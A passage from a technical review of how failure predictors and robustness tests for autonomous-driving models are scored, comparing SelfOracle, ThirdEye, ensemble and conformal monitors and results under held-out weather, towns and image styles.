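| *ThirdEye* | 5% | Average | 17% | 71% |
| *ThirdEye* | 5% | Maximum | 23% | 87% |
| Grewal and colleagues | 1% | Maximum | 72% | 95% |

Using the highest score in each window, instead of the average, makes an alarm more likely and so raises recall. The last two rows must differ in more than their thresholds, because recall rises from 87% to 95% with the stricter threshold, which can't catch more failures on the same windows. Grewal and colleagues measured the frame rate of each recording, while earlier work had assumed 15 frames per second, so the windows in the two studies covered different frames. They also tried five accepted false-alarm rates, from 5% down to 0.001%, and reported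 each predictor at the rate where it did best. They chose that rate using the test results, which probably favours every predictor somewhat.

It is not entirely clear which runs the false alarms in these two studies come from. Both studies describe counting them in sunny runs, as Stocco and Tonella did, but also describe precision as "measured in anomalous conditions". Even counting only in sunny runs doesn't guarantee high precision, since *ThirdEye*'s figures are lower than the original ones.

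Both studies summarise their results with the F3 score instead of F1. F3 treats recall as three times as important as precision, on the grounds that a missed failure costs more than a false alarm:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

SelfOracle's original precision of 28% and recall of 77% give an F1 score of 41% but an F3 score of 66%, because F3 gives more weight to recall. That weighting may suit a car that only warns its driver. But Stocco and Tonella point out that false alarms can also be dangerous if the car brakes on every alarm.

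Readers could recalculate most of these measures if every study reported the window lengths and the four counts for each condition and track. Stocco and Calzana give the counts for each driving model but combine all the injected conditions, so their results don't show how well SelfOracle did in rain alone.

### Seconds of warning

The length of the warning affects the score as much as the threshold does. Stocco and Tonella consider three seconds enough to prevent most failures in the simulator, where the car covers about 40 metres in that time at 30 mph. *ThirdEye* adds that systems that tighten seat belts before a crash need half a second to three seconds. A car that has to hand control to an inattentive driver might need longer.

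Stocco and Tonella allow three seconds to detect the danger and react to it. This seems less demanding than SelfOracle's original test, which required the alarm to come more than four seconds before the failure. Stocco and Tonella found little difference between one and three seconds of warning, but predictions got worse beyond four.

Grewal and colleagues found that recall starts to fall at shorter warning times in milder weather. They used recordings that Stocco, Nunes and colleagues had made for *ThirdEye* by adding rain, fog or snow without darkening the sky. SelfOracle's recall was 98% one second before the failure, 91% at two seconds and 62% at three. In the original, more extreme conditions, it fell only from 100% to 89%. Their best predictor, which measures disagreement among 50 separately trained copies of DAVE-2, caught every failure in the extreme conditions at all three warning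 times, with no false alarms. In milder weather, its recall fell too, to 70% at three seconds.

Stocco and Calzana were surprised that SelfOracle's AUC-PRC stayed fairly high even when they required about six seconds' warning. They suggest the test design may partly explain this. The weather intensifies gradually, so the images already look unusual well before the car fails.

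## Whether the predictor detects the coming failure or only the weather

Suppose a device sounds an alarm whenever it rains and is silent otherwise. It has no camera or other information about the car, so in rain it gives the same signal whether the car is about to leave the road or is driving perfectly well. If a tester checks for alarms before crashes in rain but counts false alarms only in sunshine, as Stocco and Tonella did, the device's precision and recall are both 100%, because it sounds before every crash and never in the sun. Their retrained autoencoder reached 90% and 91%.

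### How the rain detector scores

The device does much worse if the test also includes safe driving in bad weather. Stocco and Calzana's SelfOracle results allow a rough estimate. Their totals combine seven conditions with darkness, bad weather or both. If the device sounded in all seven, it would catch all 526 scored failures but also raise a false alarm in each of the 8,649 safe windows. Its precision would be 526 / (526 + 8,649), or about 6%, compared with 28% for the autoencoder.

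This estimate is approximate because the study ignores false alarms that directly follow another false alarm. The 8,649 windows are those left in the autoencoder's results under this rule. With all 16,242 safe windows, the device's precision would be about 3%.

The rule has the opposite effect on the device itself. Because the device's alarm never stops, each unbroken stretch of safe driving would count as one false alarm. There are at most 589 such stretches, one before each scored failure and one at the end of each of the 63 runs. The device's precision would be at least 47%, well above the autoencoder's. The device's false positive rate would still be 100%, so a study that ignores repeated alarms should report that rate next to the precision.

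The autoencoder's AUC-ROC of 0.924 suggests that it does more than recognise bad weather. A device that recognised only the weather would give every window the same score, so its AUC-ROC would be 0.5.

A predictor that used only rain intensity would be a tougher baseline. Cars fail mostly in the heavier rain, so this predictor would also score well above 0.5. The simulator sets the number of particles per second, so a tester could use that number to predict failures with almost no computation. If the autoencoder did no better, analyzing images would have added nothing beyond the rain intensity. Stocco and Calzana compared SelfOracle with DeepRoad, which also measures how unfamiliar an image is, so their comparison doesn't show whether SelfOracle would do better than rain intensity alone.

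### Warnings six seconds early

SelfOracle's AUC-PRC stayed fairly high even with about six seconds' warning, and Stocco and Calzana suspected that the gradually intensifying weather was partly responsible. The timing in their simulator supports this. The weather takes about 30 seconds to go from its lightest to its heaviest, so it changes by only a fifth of that range in six seconds. Rain heavy enough to trigger an alarm at the moment of a crash was probably almost as heavy six seconds earlier.

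The milder weather runs in *ThirdEye* are more informative on this question. They consist of 30 one-lap drives, ten each in rain, fog and snow, at intensities from 10% to 100%. The intensity seems to have stayed constant during each drive rather than building up before a failure. When Grewal and colleagues scored SelfOracle on these drives, it caught 98% of failures one second ahead but only 62% three seconds ahead. If the weather was the same at both moments, the additional alarms at one second must have had another cause, probably the changing view as the car drifted towards the edge of the road.

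The 62% could still be due to the weather alone. With the looser threshold in *ThirdEye*, SelfOracle's recall fell only from 100% to 93% over the same two seconds, so even more of its alarms could be responses to the weather.

### When detecting the weather is enough

Some operators may want a rain detector. A car intended only for dry roads should hand over control or stop once rain starts, and a driver who takes over in light rain has more time to react than one who takes over just before a crash. Counting false alarms only in sunshine, as Stocco and Tonella did, suits such a car.

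But the rest of their scoring suits it less well, because they look for an alarm shortly before each failure. A predictor therefore gets full credit for an alarm three seconds before a crash, even if it has been raining for five minutes. For a car that isn't allowed to drive in rain, that alarm is almost five minutes late. The tester should instead measure the delay from the moment the rain exceeds the permitted limit. Cai and Koutsoukos came closer to this by counting alarms as correct once precipitation had passed their limit.

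The tester should also compare the predictor with an ordinary rain sensor, which is much simpler than a neural network. The autoencoder may have the advantage that nobody has to list rain as a danger in advance. A rain sensor would give no warning of smoke or a sandstorm.

A predictor that constantly raises an alarm in rain is useless for a car that should keep driving in light rain, so the test has to include safe driving in rain.

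### Safe driving in the same weather

Guérin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that testers should judge a monitor by how well it catches a network's wrong outputs, and that good scores at recognising unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. In driving, for example, a network may cope safely with unfamiliar drizzle, and a badly trained one can steer the car off a familiar road even in full sun.

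The most direct remedy is to count alarms during safe driving in the held-out condition as false. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, collected recordings for this purpose with a small four-wheeled robot that followed a road marked with coloured tape. They distorted its camera images with 13 filters, including fog, blur and noise, until the robot left the road. They then weakened the filters and recorded 52 laps that the robot completed safely.

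Their monitor checks whether the driving model is consistent with itself. For example, it flips the camera image from left to right and gives it to the driving model again. The second steering command should be the mirror image of the first, so if the first is s and the second is s′, the uncertainty score is

u = |−s − s′|

When the image is mirrored, a steering command of 10° to the left should become 10° to the right. If it becomes only 4° to the right, the score is 6. Four other checks slightly darken the image, raise its contrast, blur it or add noise, none of which should change the steering. Unlike reconstruction error, this score depends on how the driving model responds to the weather. If the steering stays consistent in rain, the score stays low. The best checks identified up to 65% of external disturbances on the robot and up to 54% in the Udacity simulator.

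Including safe drives in milder weather is not enough. If the safe laps have light fog and the failures have heavy fog, a predictor that only measures fog can still separate them. The tester should compare safe and failing moments at the same weather intensity. This is possible because a car in steady rain may get through four bends and leave the road at the fifth. Ideally, the comparison would also use the same bend, since otherwise a predictor that only recognises sharp bends could do well. Small changes to the car's starting position might be enough to make it pass a bend on one lap and fail there on the next.

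Combining different intensities in one score can hide the problem. Suppose a test produces 100 windows in light rain, 5 of them just before a failure, and 100 in heavy rain, 50 just before a failure. A gauge with only two readings, "light" and "heavy", has an AUC-ROC of 0.78 across all 200 windows, with ties counted as half, but only 0.5 within each intensity. SelfOracle's 0.924 combines all intensities of seven conditions, so part of it may come from differences of this kind.

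In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) report both kinds of result for Alpamayo R1, a newer driving model with 10 billion parameters. The model plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes an explanation, such as that it is slowing because the car ahead is braking. They altered the images of 1,996 recorded scenes in eight ways: four strengths of noise, two of fog, and darker and brighter light. An alarm went off if the explanation differed by even one word from the one for the unaltered image.

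Across the eight alterations, the share of changed explanations had a correlation of 0.99 with the average change in the planned path, though that figure is based on only eight points. Within a single alteration, the correlation between a changed explanation and the change in the path was only 0.38 to 0.64. Changed explanations are therefore an excellent guide to which alteration is worst, but a much weaker one to which scenes are dangerous under a given alteration.

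The table gives results for four of the alterations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj count a scene as unsafe if the altered image moves the planned path by more than 5 metres.

| Alteration | Unsafe scenes | Correlation within the condition | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 18% | 0.64 | 77% | 4% |
| Heavy fog | 47% | 0.50 | 60% | 10% |
| Darkness | 52% | 0.48 | 64% | 13% |
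| Strongest noise | 71% | 0.38 | 63% | 27% |

The alarm is informative within each condition, since its recall is always well above its false positive rate. But it works worst in the strongest noise, where most of the plans change. Precision does not show this decline, since it was 82% in light fog and 85% in the strongest noise. An alarm that was always on would have a precision of 18% in light fog and 71% in the strongest noise.

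These "unsafe" scenes are not failures as defined in the weather tests. Under the formula in *Lost in Fog*, shifting each of the path's 64 points by about 0.6 metres gives a total of 5 metres, and the new path may be as good as the old one. Heavy fog increased the average distance between the predicted path and the one the car actually took by only 9 centimetres, from 2.00 to 2.09 metres. The test was also open-loop, so no car left the road.

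Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested an existing model and trained no monitor, so they held no condition out of training. Their alarm needs a clean copy of each image for comparison, which a car driving through fog doesn't have. They suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, but have not tested this.

### Failures in sunshine

Another way to remove the weather's influence is to make the car fail in a supported condition, where a rain detector would miss every failure. Well-trained models rarely fail in sunshine, so *ThirdEye* used deliberately faulty ones. A tool called DeepCrime retrained DAVE-2 with mistakes that developers make, such as wrong steering labels or an unsuitable learning rate. The researchers discarded the versions that failed constantly and tested each of the other 20 for one lap in sunshine. These laps produced about two thirds of the study's 349 failures.

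The study's own predictor uses attention maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would change the steering. The software reduces noise by averaging the maps of 20 slightly altered copies of the image. In normal driving, the bright areas mostly follow the edges of the road, but before a failure, more of them lie in the background. The researchers tried three ways to turn each map into a score. The map's change since the previous image and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it both worked better than its average brightness.

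Grewal and colleagues tested two measures of steering uncertainty on the same three sets of drives. One uses dropout, which switches off random parts of one network, and the other uses an ensemble of separately trained copies of DAVE-2. The table shows the share of failures each predictor caught three seconds ahead, and the last column gives each predictor's precision on the faulty models. Neither study separates rain, fog and snow.

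| Study | Predictor | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty models in sun | Precision, faulty models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ThirdEye* | Attention maps, change between images | 100% | 94% | 100% | 69% |
| *ThirdEye* | SelfOracle, highest score per window | 77% | 93% | 54% | 40% |
| *ThirdEye* | SelfOracle, average score per window | 68% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Grewal and colleagues | Attention maps, change between images | 93% | 62% | 91% | 41% |
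| Grewal and colleagues | SelfOracle, highest score per window | 89% | 62% | 41% | 56% |
| Grewal and colleagues | Dropout, 32 runs per image | 96% | 63% | 88% | 60% |
| Grewal and colleagues | Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 79% | 87% | 100% |
| Grewal and colleagues | Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 70% | 81% | 94% |

The version in the third row is closest to SelfOracle's original design, which used average scores. It caught 68% of failures three seconds ahead in extreme weather, but only 3% in sunshine. This suggests that most of its early alarms in bad weather were responses to the weather. It did catch 59% of failures in sunshine one second ahead, probably because the view from the edge of the road looks unusual. The alarm can come even later. In one example in *ThirdEye*, a faulty model missed a right-hand bend and drove straight on, and the reconstruction error passed the threshold only after the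 car had left the road.

Taking the highest score in each window makes SelfOracle more sensitive, but its recall on sunny failures still fell sharply when it had to predict them further ahead. Recall dropped from 97% at one second ahead to 54% at three seconds in *ThirdEye*, and from 82% to 41% in the study by Grewal and colleagues.

The attention maps seem far better, with recall of 99% or 100% at all three warning times. But this part of the test has a weakness like the one in the rain test. The researchers counted false alarms on sunny laps driven by the normal DAVE-2, while the failures came from the faulty versions, so a detector that raised an alarm whenever a faulty version was driving would have perfect recall and no false alarms. The attention maps come from the network that is driving, so they could show that it is faulty long before any particular failure. *ThirdEye* attributes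 the steady results to these models' high internal uncertainty, which is always present. A fairer test would count alarms while a faulty model is driving safely. Ayerdi and colleagues recorded 60 such laps with their robot, using models with milder faults.

SelfOracle doesn't have this advantage because it receives only the camera images, and the same seems to be true of the ensembles. Grewal and colleagues used recordings of the faulty models' drives, but their ensembles contained only copies of DAVE-2 that could complete several sunny laps. The study therefore seems to have measured how much working models disagreed about images from a badly driven car. This is better evidence that a predictor can recognise an approaching failure in a familiar condition. The ensemble of 10 predicted every failure one second ahead and 87% three seconds ahead, with no false alarms on the normal model's sunny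 laps.

An ensemble of five copies took 2.5 milliseconds per image on the researchers' computer, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. On the faulty models, it predicted failures three seconds ahead as well as an ensemble of 50 copies did. The attention maps took about a hundred times as long as the ensembles and may be too slow for a moving car.

*ThirdEye* reports that attention maps achieved an F3 score of 80% in extreme weather, compared with 33% for SelfOracle, a 142% improvement. But SelfOracle's reported average precision of 23% and recall of 87% would give an F3 score of about 68%, not 33%. This discrepancy could come from averaging very uneven results or from an error, so precision and recall are a safer basis for comparison.

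### Monitors tested on unseen routes and scenes

Both SelfOracle and the ensembles learn only from ordinary driving. A monitor can instead learn from recorded failures, which should help it tell danger from unfamiliarity. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, built one that reads a driving model's internal activity without changing the model. It works with models that store information about nearby road users, the car itself and the map as separate lists of numbers, called tokens.

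The monitor gives each token a risk score ℓ, using a different set of weights for each of the three kinds. It then combines the N scores with the formula

g = log[(e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂ + … + e^ℓN) / N]

The result lies between the average and the highest score. Suppose nine tokens score −4 and one, perhaps a pedestrian stepping into the road, scores 3. The average is −3.3, a risk of about 4%, but the formula gives 0.7, a risk of about 67%. One dangerous road user can therefore trigger an alarm even if everything else looks safe. Dividing by N keeps a crowded street from raising the score just because it has more tokens.

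Liang and colleagues trained the monitor to recognise the last two seconds before a failure, which they define as a collision, running a red light or stop sign, or leaving the planned route. They used 220 routes in CARLA: 132 for training, 44 for choosing settings and 44 for testing. The routes cover several towns and kinds of weather, and every safe frame on the test routes can produce a false alarm. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever it rained would therefore score badly, unless failures were heavily concentrated in rain.

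On the test routes, the monitor ranked frames better than a simple alternative that measures how much the car's plans and controls have changed in recent moments. For the driving model DriveTransformer, the monitor's AUC-ROC was 0.833, compared with 0.715 for the alternative. The monitor's advantage was less consistent for warnings. With thresholds chosen on the validation routes, it caught 44% of DriveTransformer's failures, while the alternative caught 60% and raised slightly fewer false alarms. For the other two driving models, UniAD and VAD, the monitor caught more failures than the alternative.

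Liang and colleagues then tested the same monitors, without retraining, on 220 new routes and on 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark. The recall figures below use the thresholds from the original validation routes.

| Driving model | AUC-ROC, original test routes | AUC-ROC, 220 new routes | AUC-ROC, other benchmark | Recall, 220 new routes | Recall, other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 72% | 68% |
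| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.864 | 0.829 | 72% | 50% |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.923 | 0.878 | 69% | 65% |

False positive rates were between 2.7% and 6.4%. At 5%, alarms sound for an average of three seconds in each minute of safe driving. These results are good evidence that the monitor works on new routes, but Liang and colleagues did not hold out any weather condition. A monitor trained on failures in rain may have learned only what failures in rain look like. They also don't break down the main results by weather, so the results don't show whether the monitor can tell safe from dangerous driving when all of it is in rain.

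Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) focus on limiting missed failures in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They draw the car's planned path on the camera image and ask a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text, whether the path is safe. A path is unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds causes a collision. Without further adjustment, the model Qwen flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe paths, and the model Cosmos flagged 39.1%.

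The researchers improve on this with conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past cases. Suppose the tester has 99 unsafe paths and gives each a score of 1 − p, where p is the monitor's estimated probability that the path is unsafe. The cases the monitor would most easily miss score highest. The tester uses the 90th-lowest score as the threshold, and any new path scoring at or below it triggers an alarm. If a new unsafe path comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance of an alarm is at least 90%.

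The full method uses the probability from a simple classifier that reads the vision-language model's internal activity, and gives more weight to past scenes that resemble the current one. It flagged 89.6% of unsafe paths with Qwen and 88.4% with Cosmos, close to the target of 90%, but it also flagged 51.8% of safe paths with Qwen and 44.5% with Cosmos. About 16% of the test frames were unsafe, so about 25% of the alarms with Qwen and 28% with Cosmos were correct, compared with 16% if every frame were flagged.

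Marques and colleagues held out whole scenarios from Fail2Drive, a benchmark of unusual driving situations in CARLA. But all the scenarios, including those used to set the threshold, came from the same three families, which involve hard braking, pedestrians on the road and a wall. The test measures how well the monitor handles new examples of familiar dangers. Even for these, the 90% guarantee doesn't strictly apply, because neighbouring video frames are not independent and the new scenarios may differ from the old ones. There would be even less reason to expect it to hold in weather absent from the past cases.

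The guarantee also limits only missed failures, so a monitor that flags every path satisfies it. A simpler version of the monitor, which used the vision-language model's own answer in place of the classifier, flagged over 99% of unsafe paths but also at least 95.6% of safe ones.

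## How driving performance changes with the condition held out

A driving model's failure rate depends on which condition the tester holds out of training, and several research groups have measured this by varying that condition. They evaluate the driving model and its perception by counting completed drives, scoring planned paths or checking how well a network finds cars and people in images.

### CARLA and NoCrash

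Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced the simulator and an early comparison of this kind in *CARLA*. They trained driving systems in one town and four weather settings: clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain, and daytime after rain. They then tested the systems in a second town and in two new settings, cloudy daytime and soft rain at sunset. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination in time, even if it hit something on the way. The table shows the percentage of successful drives for an imitation-learning network and for a modular system, which has separate programs for perception, planning and control.

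| System and task | Training conditions | New weather | New town | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning, whole route | 86 | 84 | 40 | 44 |
| Imitation learning, whole route with traffic | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| Modular system, whole route | 80 | 94 | 24 | 47 |
| Modular system, straight road | 98 | 100 | 92 | 50 |

The imitation network's success rate fell by one or two points in new weather and by more than half in a new town. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to training in four kinds of weather but only one town. The new weather also combined rain and sunset, which the network had already seen separately in training, so the result is weak evidence of how a car would perform if it had never driven in rain. The later weather set in *CIRL*, on which driving models completed few drives, includes medium rain at noon and hard rain at sunset.

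The modular system's results show that the effects of two changes can't simply be added. On straight roads, it did well when only the weather or only the town was new, but it completed only half of its drives when both were new. On whole routes, it did better with both changes than with a new town alone.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter benchmark, NoCrash, in which any collision above a set force ends the drive as a failure. The training weather includes heavy rain at noon, and the new weather is soft rain at sunset and sunset after rain, so the held-out rain is lighter than the rain in training. Dense traffic reduced the best network's completion rate far more than the new town and weather did. On empty streets, the network completed 97% of drives in the training conditions and 90% in the new town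 and weather. In dense traffic, those figures were 42% and 24%.

Codevilla and colleagues also trained the same network twelve times with different random seeds. They report that the seed alone could change the success rate by up to 42% in dense traffic. Starting from a pretrained encoder reduced the variation on empty streets from 23% to 4%, but in dense traffic only from 42% to 38%. A ten-point difference between two conditions may therefore be due to the seed if the researchers trained only one network.

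Newer CARLA benchmarks, such as Leaderboard 2.0 and Bench2Drive, have largely replaced these tests. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) points out that researchers usually train models on the same kinds of situation that these benchmarks test. The newer benchmarks may measure driving skill well, but they are a weaker test of unseen conditions.

### Five factors

Mallak and Maalouf (2026) vary the unseen condition more systematically in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*. They describe each condition by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night), and other road users (cars or animals). They tested only some of the 96 possible conditions (2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2).

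The distance between two conditions is the number of factors on which they differ. A dry summer day on a rural road is at distance one from a dry summer night on a rural road and at distance two from a rainy summer day in a city. This measure is easy to compute, but it gives every change the same weight, so a change from day to night counts as much as a change from summer to autumn.

The tests are closed-loop and run in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. When the network steers away from the recorded path, VISTA redraws the view from the car's new position. A drive lasts at most 200 steps at 30 images per second, or just under seven seconds. This is much shorter than a CARLA route, so a slow drift has little time to become a failure. A drive succeeds if the car completes all 200 steps without a failure such as a collision or leaving the road.

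Mallak and Maalouf compared each network's success in a new condition with its success in its training condition. The table shows the average drops in success when one factor changed.

| Change | Drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Night to day | 67.4% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
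| Autumn to spring | 84.6% |

Driving by day after training at night was much harder than the reverse. Daylight is not difficult in itself, so the drop in performance depends on the training condition as well as the test condition. NVIDIA's demonstration car had a similar problem when the sun came out after a rainy spell.

Mallak and Maalouf suggest that cities are hard because they are cluttered and hide parts of the view, and that night changes the brightness of the whole image. They argue that moderate rain leaves most of the scene's structure visible. This is plausible, but the evidence on rain is limited. Rain appears only on urban roads in their detailed results, so testing the effect of weather alone requires a network trained on dry urban roads. Only one of the networks they describe had this training. It succeeded in 93.1% of rainy drives, which is 6.9 points below a perfect score,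 so the average for rain probably comes from this network alone.

That network also had a pretrained encoder, which made it unusually robust. A network with the same encoder, trained only on dry rural roads in daylight, lost 7.9 points at night. For networks of this kind, rain and darkness may be about equally hard. The 31% average for night probably includes much weaker networks, so it isn't directly comparable to the 7% for rain.

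The 84.6% drop from autumn to spring needs similar caution. The only autumn-trained network that Mallak and Maalouf describe learned from a single recording, so its failures in spring may have been due more to that road than to the season.

### Several changes at once

If the effects of separate changes added up, moving from rural days to urban nights would lower driving performance by about 62%. The average drop was 28.6%, slightly less than for either change alone. Urban roads, rain and animals together lowered performance by 22.3%, although their separate drops add up to 48%. Other combinations caused much larger drops. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered performance by 81.0%, and adding animals increased the drop only to 82.6%.

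Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes urban nights easier by restoring visible edges. Their results for one network suggest another explanation. The network uses BLIP-2, an encoder pretrained on images and text, and was trained only on dry rural roads with cars, on summer days. The table shows its success on urban roads in summer.

| Urban condition | With cars | With animals |
|---|---|---|
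| Dry, day | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| Rain, day | 80.7% | 84.8% |
| Dry, night | 84.8% | 86.0% |

The network did 20 points better in daytime rain than on a dry day, likely because the recordings show different streets and the dry daytime ones are harder to drive. Street lighting can't explain the difference. The shape of the road is not among the five factors, so a test meant to change only the weather may also change the road's shape. If so, part of the 31% drop for urban roads may come from a few difficult streets.

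### The training condition and the encoder

The results also depended on the supported condition. Mallak and Maalouf trained the same kind of network on five recordings from each of three conditions, all made during the day on rural roads with cars.

| Training condition | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, snow | 98.0% | 49.1% | 40.5% |
| Spring, dry | 77.0% | 40.6% | 27.7% |
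| Summer, dry | 65.5% | 50.0% | 36.3% |

They conclude that training in winter snow gives the best protection against a single change. But the three networks faced different changes. In their detailed results, the only condition one change away from the winter training condition replaces cars with animals, which is one of the milder changes. The summer network's single changes include night and urban roads. The 98% may therefore show only that replacing cars with animals didn't disturb the winter network.

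The available conditions two steps from winter snow are dry rural days in the other three seasons. The winter network succeeded in only about half of these drives, although most people would call them easier than driving in snow. A fairer comparison would test all three networks in the same conditions, none of which appeared in any network's training.

Pretrained encoders made a larger difference. Each network in the next table trained on 14 recordings of dry rural roads on summer days. The convolutional network is the same general type as DAVE-2. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. In the last three rows, the transformer receives features from a pretrained encoder that stays fixed during training.

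| Network | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Vision transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Transformer with DINO | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| Transformer with CLIP | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

The convolutional network and the plain transformer both succeeded in every drive in their training condition, and most of the drop in their success rates came with the first change. The three networks with pretrained encoders never fell below 81.9%, and all did better with three changes than with two. Each column averages over a different set of conditions, and the three-change set contains some easy ones, such as rural winter snow with animals, where the BLIP-2 network succeeded in 98.7% of drives, so the improvement doesn't mean that more change makes driving easier.

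The conditions were new to these driving networks but probably not to their encoders. The encoders' processing time ranged from about 17 milliseconds per image for the plain transformer to 2.4 seconds for BLIP-2, during which a car at 30 mph travels more than 30 metres. DINO took about 2.4 times as long as the plain transformer, and CLIP about four times as long.

Training on more conditions improved driving in some conditions and worsened it in others. When Mallak and Maalouf added rural nights to the BLIP-2 network's training, its success rate on dry urban days rose from 60.6% to 70.1%, although it had still never trained in a city. Adding dry urban days as well raised its success rate in urban rain from 78.7% to 93.1% but lowered it in winter snow from 99.4% to 94.1%.

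More recordings of the same condition seem to help less. Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the recordings from five to 14, but they compare a network trained in spring with one trained in summer. For two networks trained in summer, the gain was only 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%.

They acknowledge that the study relies on simulation and coarse categories, with no separate intensities of rain.

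### The same road with a different appearance

A tester can separate the effect of weather from that of the road by keeping the scene and changing only how it looks. *The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to redraw camera images from 2,304 scenes in NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded drives. Each scene has ten new versions, including heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk, light dust, motion blur and the look of an old photograph. The road and traffic stay almost the same, so the human driver's path is still a valid reference.

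The study tested three planning models, each in three versions. The standard version was trained only on real images, and the "varied" version was also trained on five of the artificial styles. The third version was trained only on real images but used a fixed pretrained encoder, DINOv3. All three versions were scored on the other five styles, using an extended form of NAVSIM's score out of 100.

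| Model | Version | Original images | Unseen styles | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent TransFuser | Standard | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% |
| Latent TransFuser | Varied | 85.2 | 81.9 | 3.8% |
| Latent TransFuser | DINOv3 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | Standard | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% |
| DiffusionDrive | Varied | 86.6 | 82.0 | 5.3% |
| DiffusionDrive | DINOv3 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | Standard | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% |
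| GTRS-Dense | Varied | 87.9 | 85.2 | 3.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | DINOv3 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 0.7% |

Part of the overall score measures whether the planned path stays within the drivable area, which is close to the definition of failure in the weather tests. The share of Latent TransFuser's plans that left this area rose from 7.6% to 12.5% in the standard version, but only from 6.0% to 6.4% with DINOv3.

Keeping the encoder fixed helped on the unseen styles. With a smaller DINOv3 encoder, Latent TransFuser scored 86.4 on the original images whether or not the encoder was trained along with the planner. On the unseen styles, it scored 84.5 with the fixed encoder and 79.9 with the trained one. Training on ordinary driving had apparently removed much of the encoder's robustness, but this didn't show in the scores on the original images.

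This design gives better evidence about appearance than VISTA recordings of different roads do. However, the test is open-loop, and Wang and colleagues combine the five test styles without giving a separate score for heavy rain.

Gerstenecker and colleagues use a similar pairing to test 17 kinds of alteration, none of which is weather. Their benchmark has 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one has a familiar situation and the other an altered one, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. Across seven driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes.

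Changing the look of something the car has to brake for had a fairly small effect, lowering a combined measure of driving score and success rate by an average of 7.2% for the four strongest models. When the altered route required an unfamiliar response, such as stopping for a completely blocked road, the average drop was 53.6%. The closest case to weather is a stop sign partly covered by snow or stickers. Three of the four models handled altered signs, but the fourth, SimLingo, broke the stop rule in 33% of cases, up from 6%.

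One of the seven models, PlanT 2.0, gets the exact positions of nearby objects from the simulator instead of using a camera, so rain or darkness couldn't affect it. Its success rate still fell from 85% to 58%, the largest relative drop of the seven. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, the model's combined score fell from 100 to 0. A car that is very robust to weather can therefore still fail when the situation is slightly unusual.

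### Where detectors stop working

Driving systems that locate other vehicles with a separate detector can also fail because the detector misses one. In their tests of three detectors, Li and colleagues also compared single and combined weather effects. They varied fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground from 0 to 1. In their fog, the share of light from an object that reaches the camera is

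share = e^(−0.06sd)

where s is the fog setting and d is the distance. At half strength, about 22% of the light from a car 50 metres away gets through, and at full strength about 5%.

Three detectors and five effects give 15 cases in which only one effect varies. In ten of them, the detector met the required F1 score of 0.65 even with the effect at full strength. When two or three effects varied together, 38 of the 48 cases included settings at which the detector failed. A test that held out only one of these effects could easily produce no failures, even if the detector was unreliable in the mixtures that occur on real roads.

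These counts depend on the required score. Lowering it to 0.60 reduces the number of cases with failures, single and combined, from 43 to 25 out of 63. Reporting only that a detector "fails in fog" therefore omits both the amount of fog and the required score.

The boundary also changes from one image to the next. In one sequence from a real drive, Li and colleagues set both fog and low light to a quarter of full strength. YOLO11s found two of four vehicles in the first frame, one in the second and two in the third, so its F1 score fell from 0.67 to 0.40 and then recovered. A driving system that uses recent frames might not react to such a brief lapse, so a detection failure does not necessarily cause a driving failure.

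Testing every combination of three effects at nine levels each requires 729 settings. Li and colleagues reduced this to about 69 by choosing each new setting based on how much they expected it to clarify where the detector passes and fails. The same approach could help find the rain intensity at which a driving model leaves the road, but each setting would need its own set of closed-loop drives. Li and colleagues also leave open whether boundaries found with artificial weather hold in real weather on new roads.

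### Whether rain is a hard condition

In 2022, Wu and Deng introduced the common detection benchmark with sunny training images. *GIFT* (2026) lists the average precision of their original method alongside that of its own method, which adapts DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, while changing less than 1% of its parameters.

| Test images | Wu and Deng's method | *GIFT* |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 56.1 | 76.0 |
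| Clear night | 36.6 | 63.3 |
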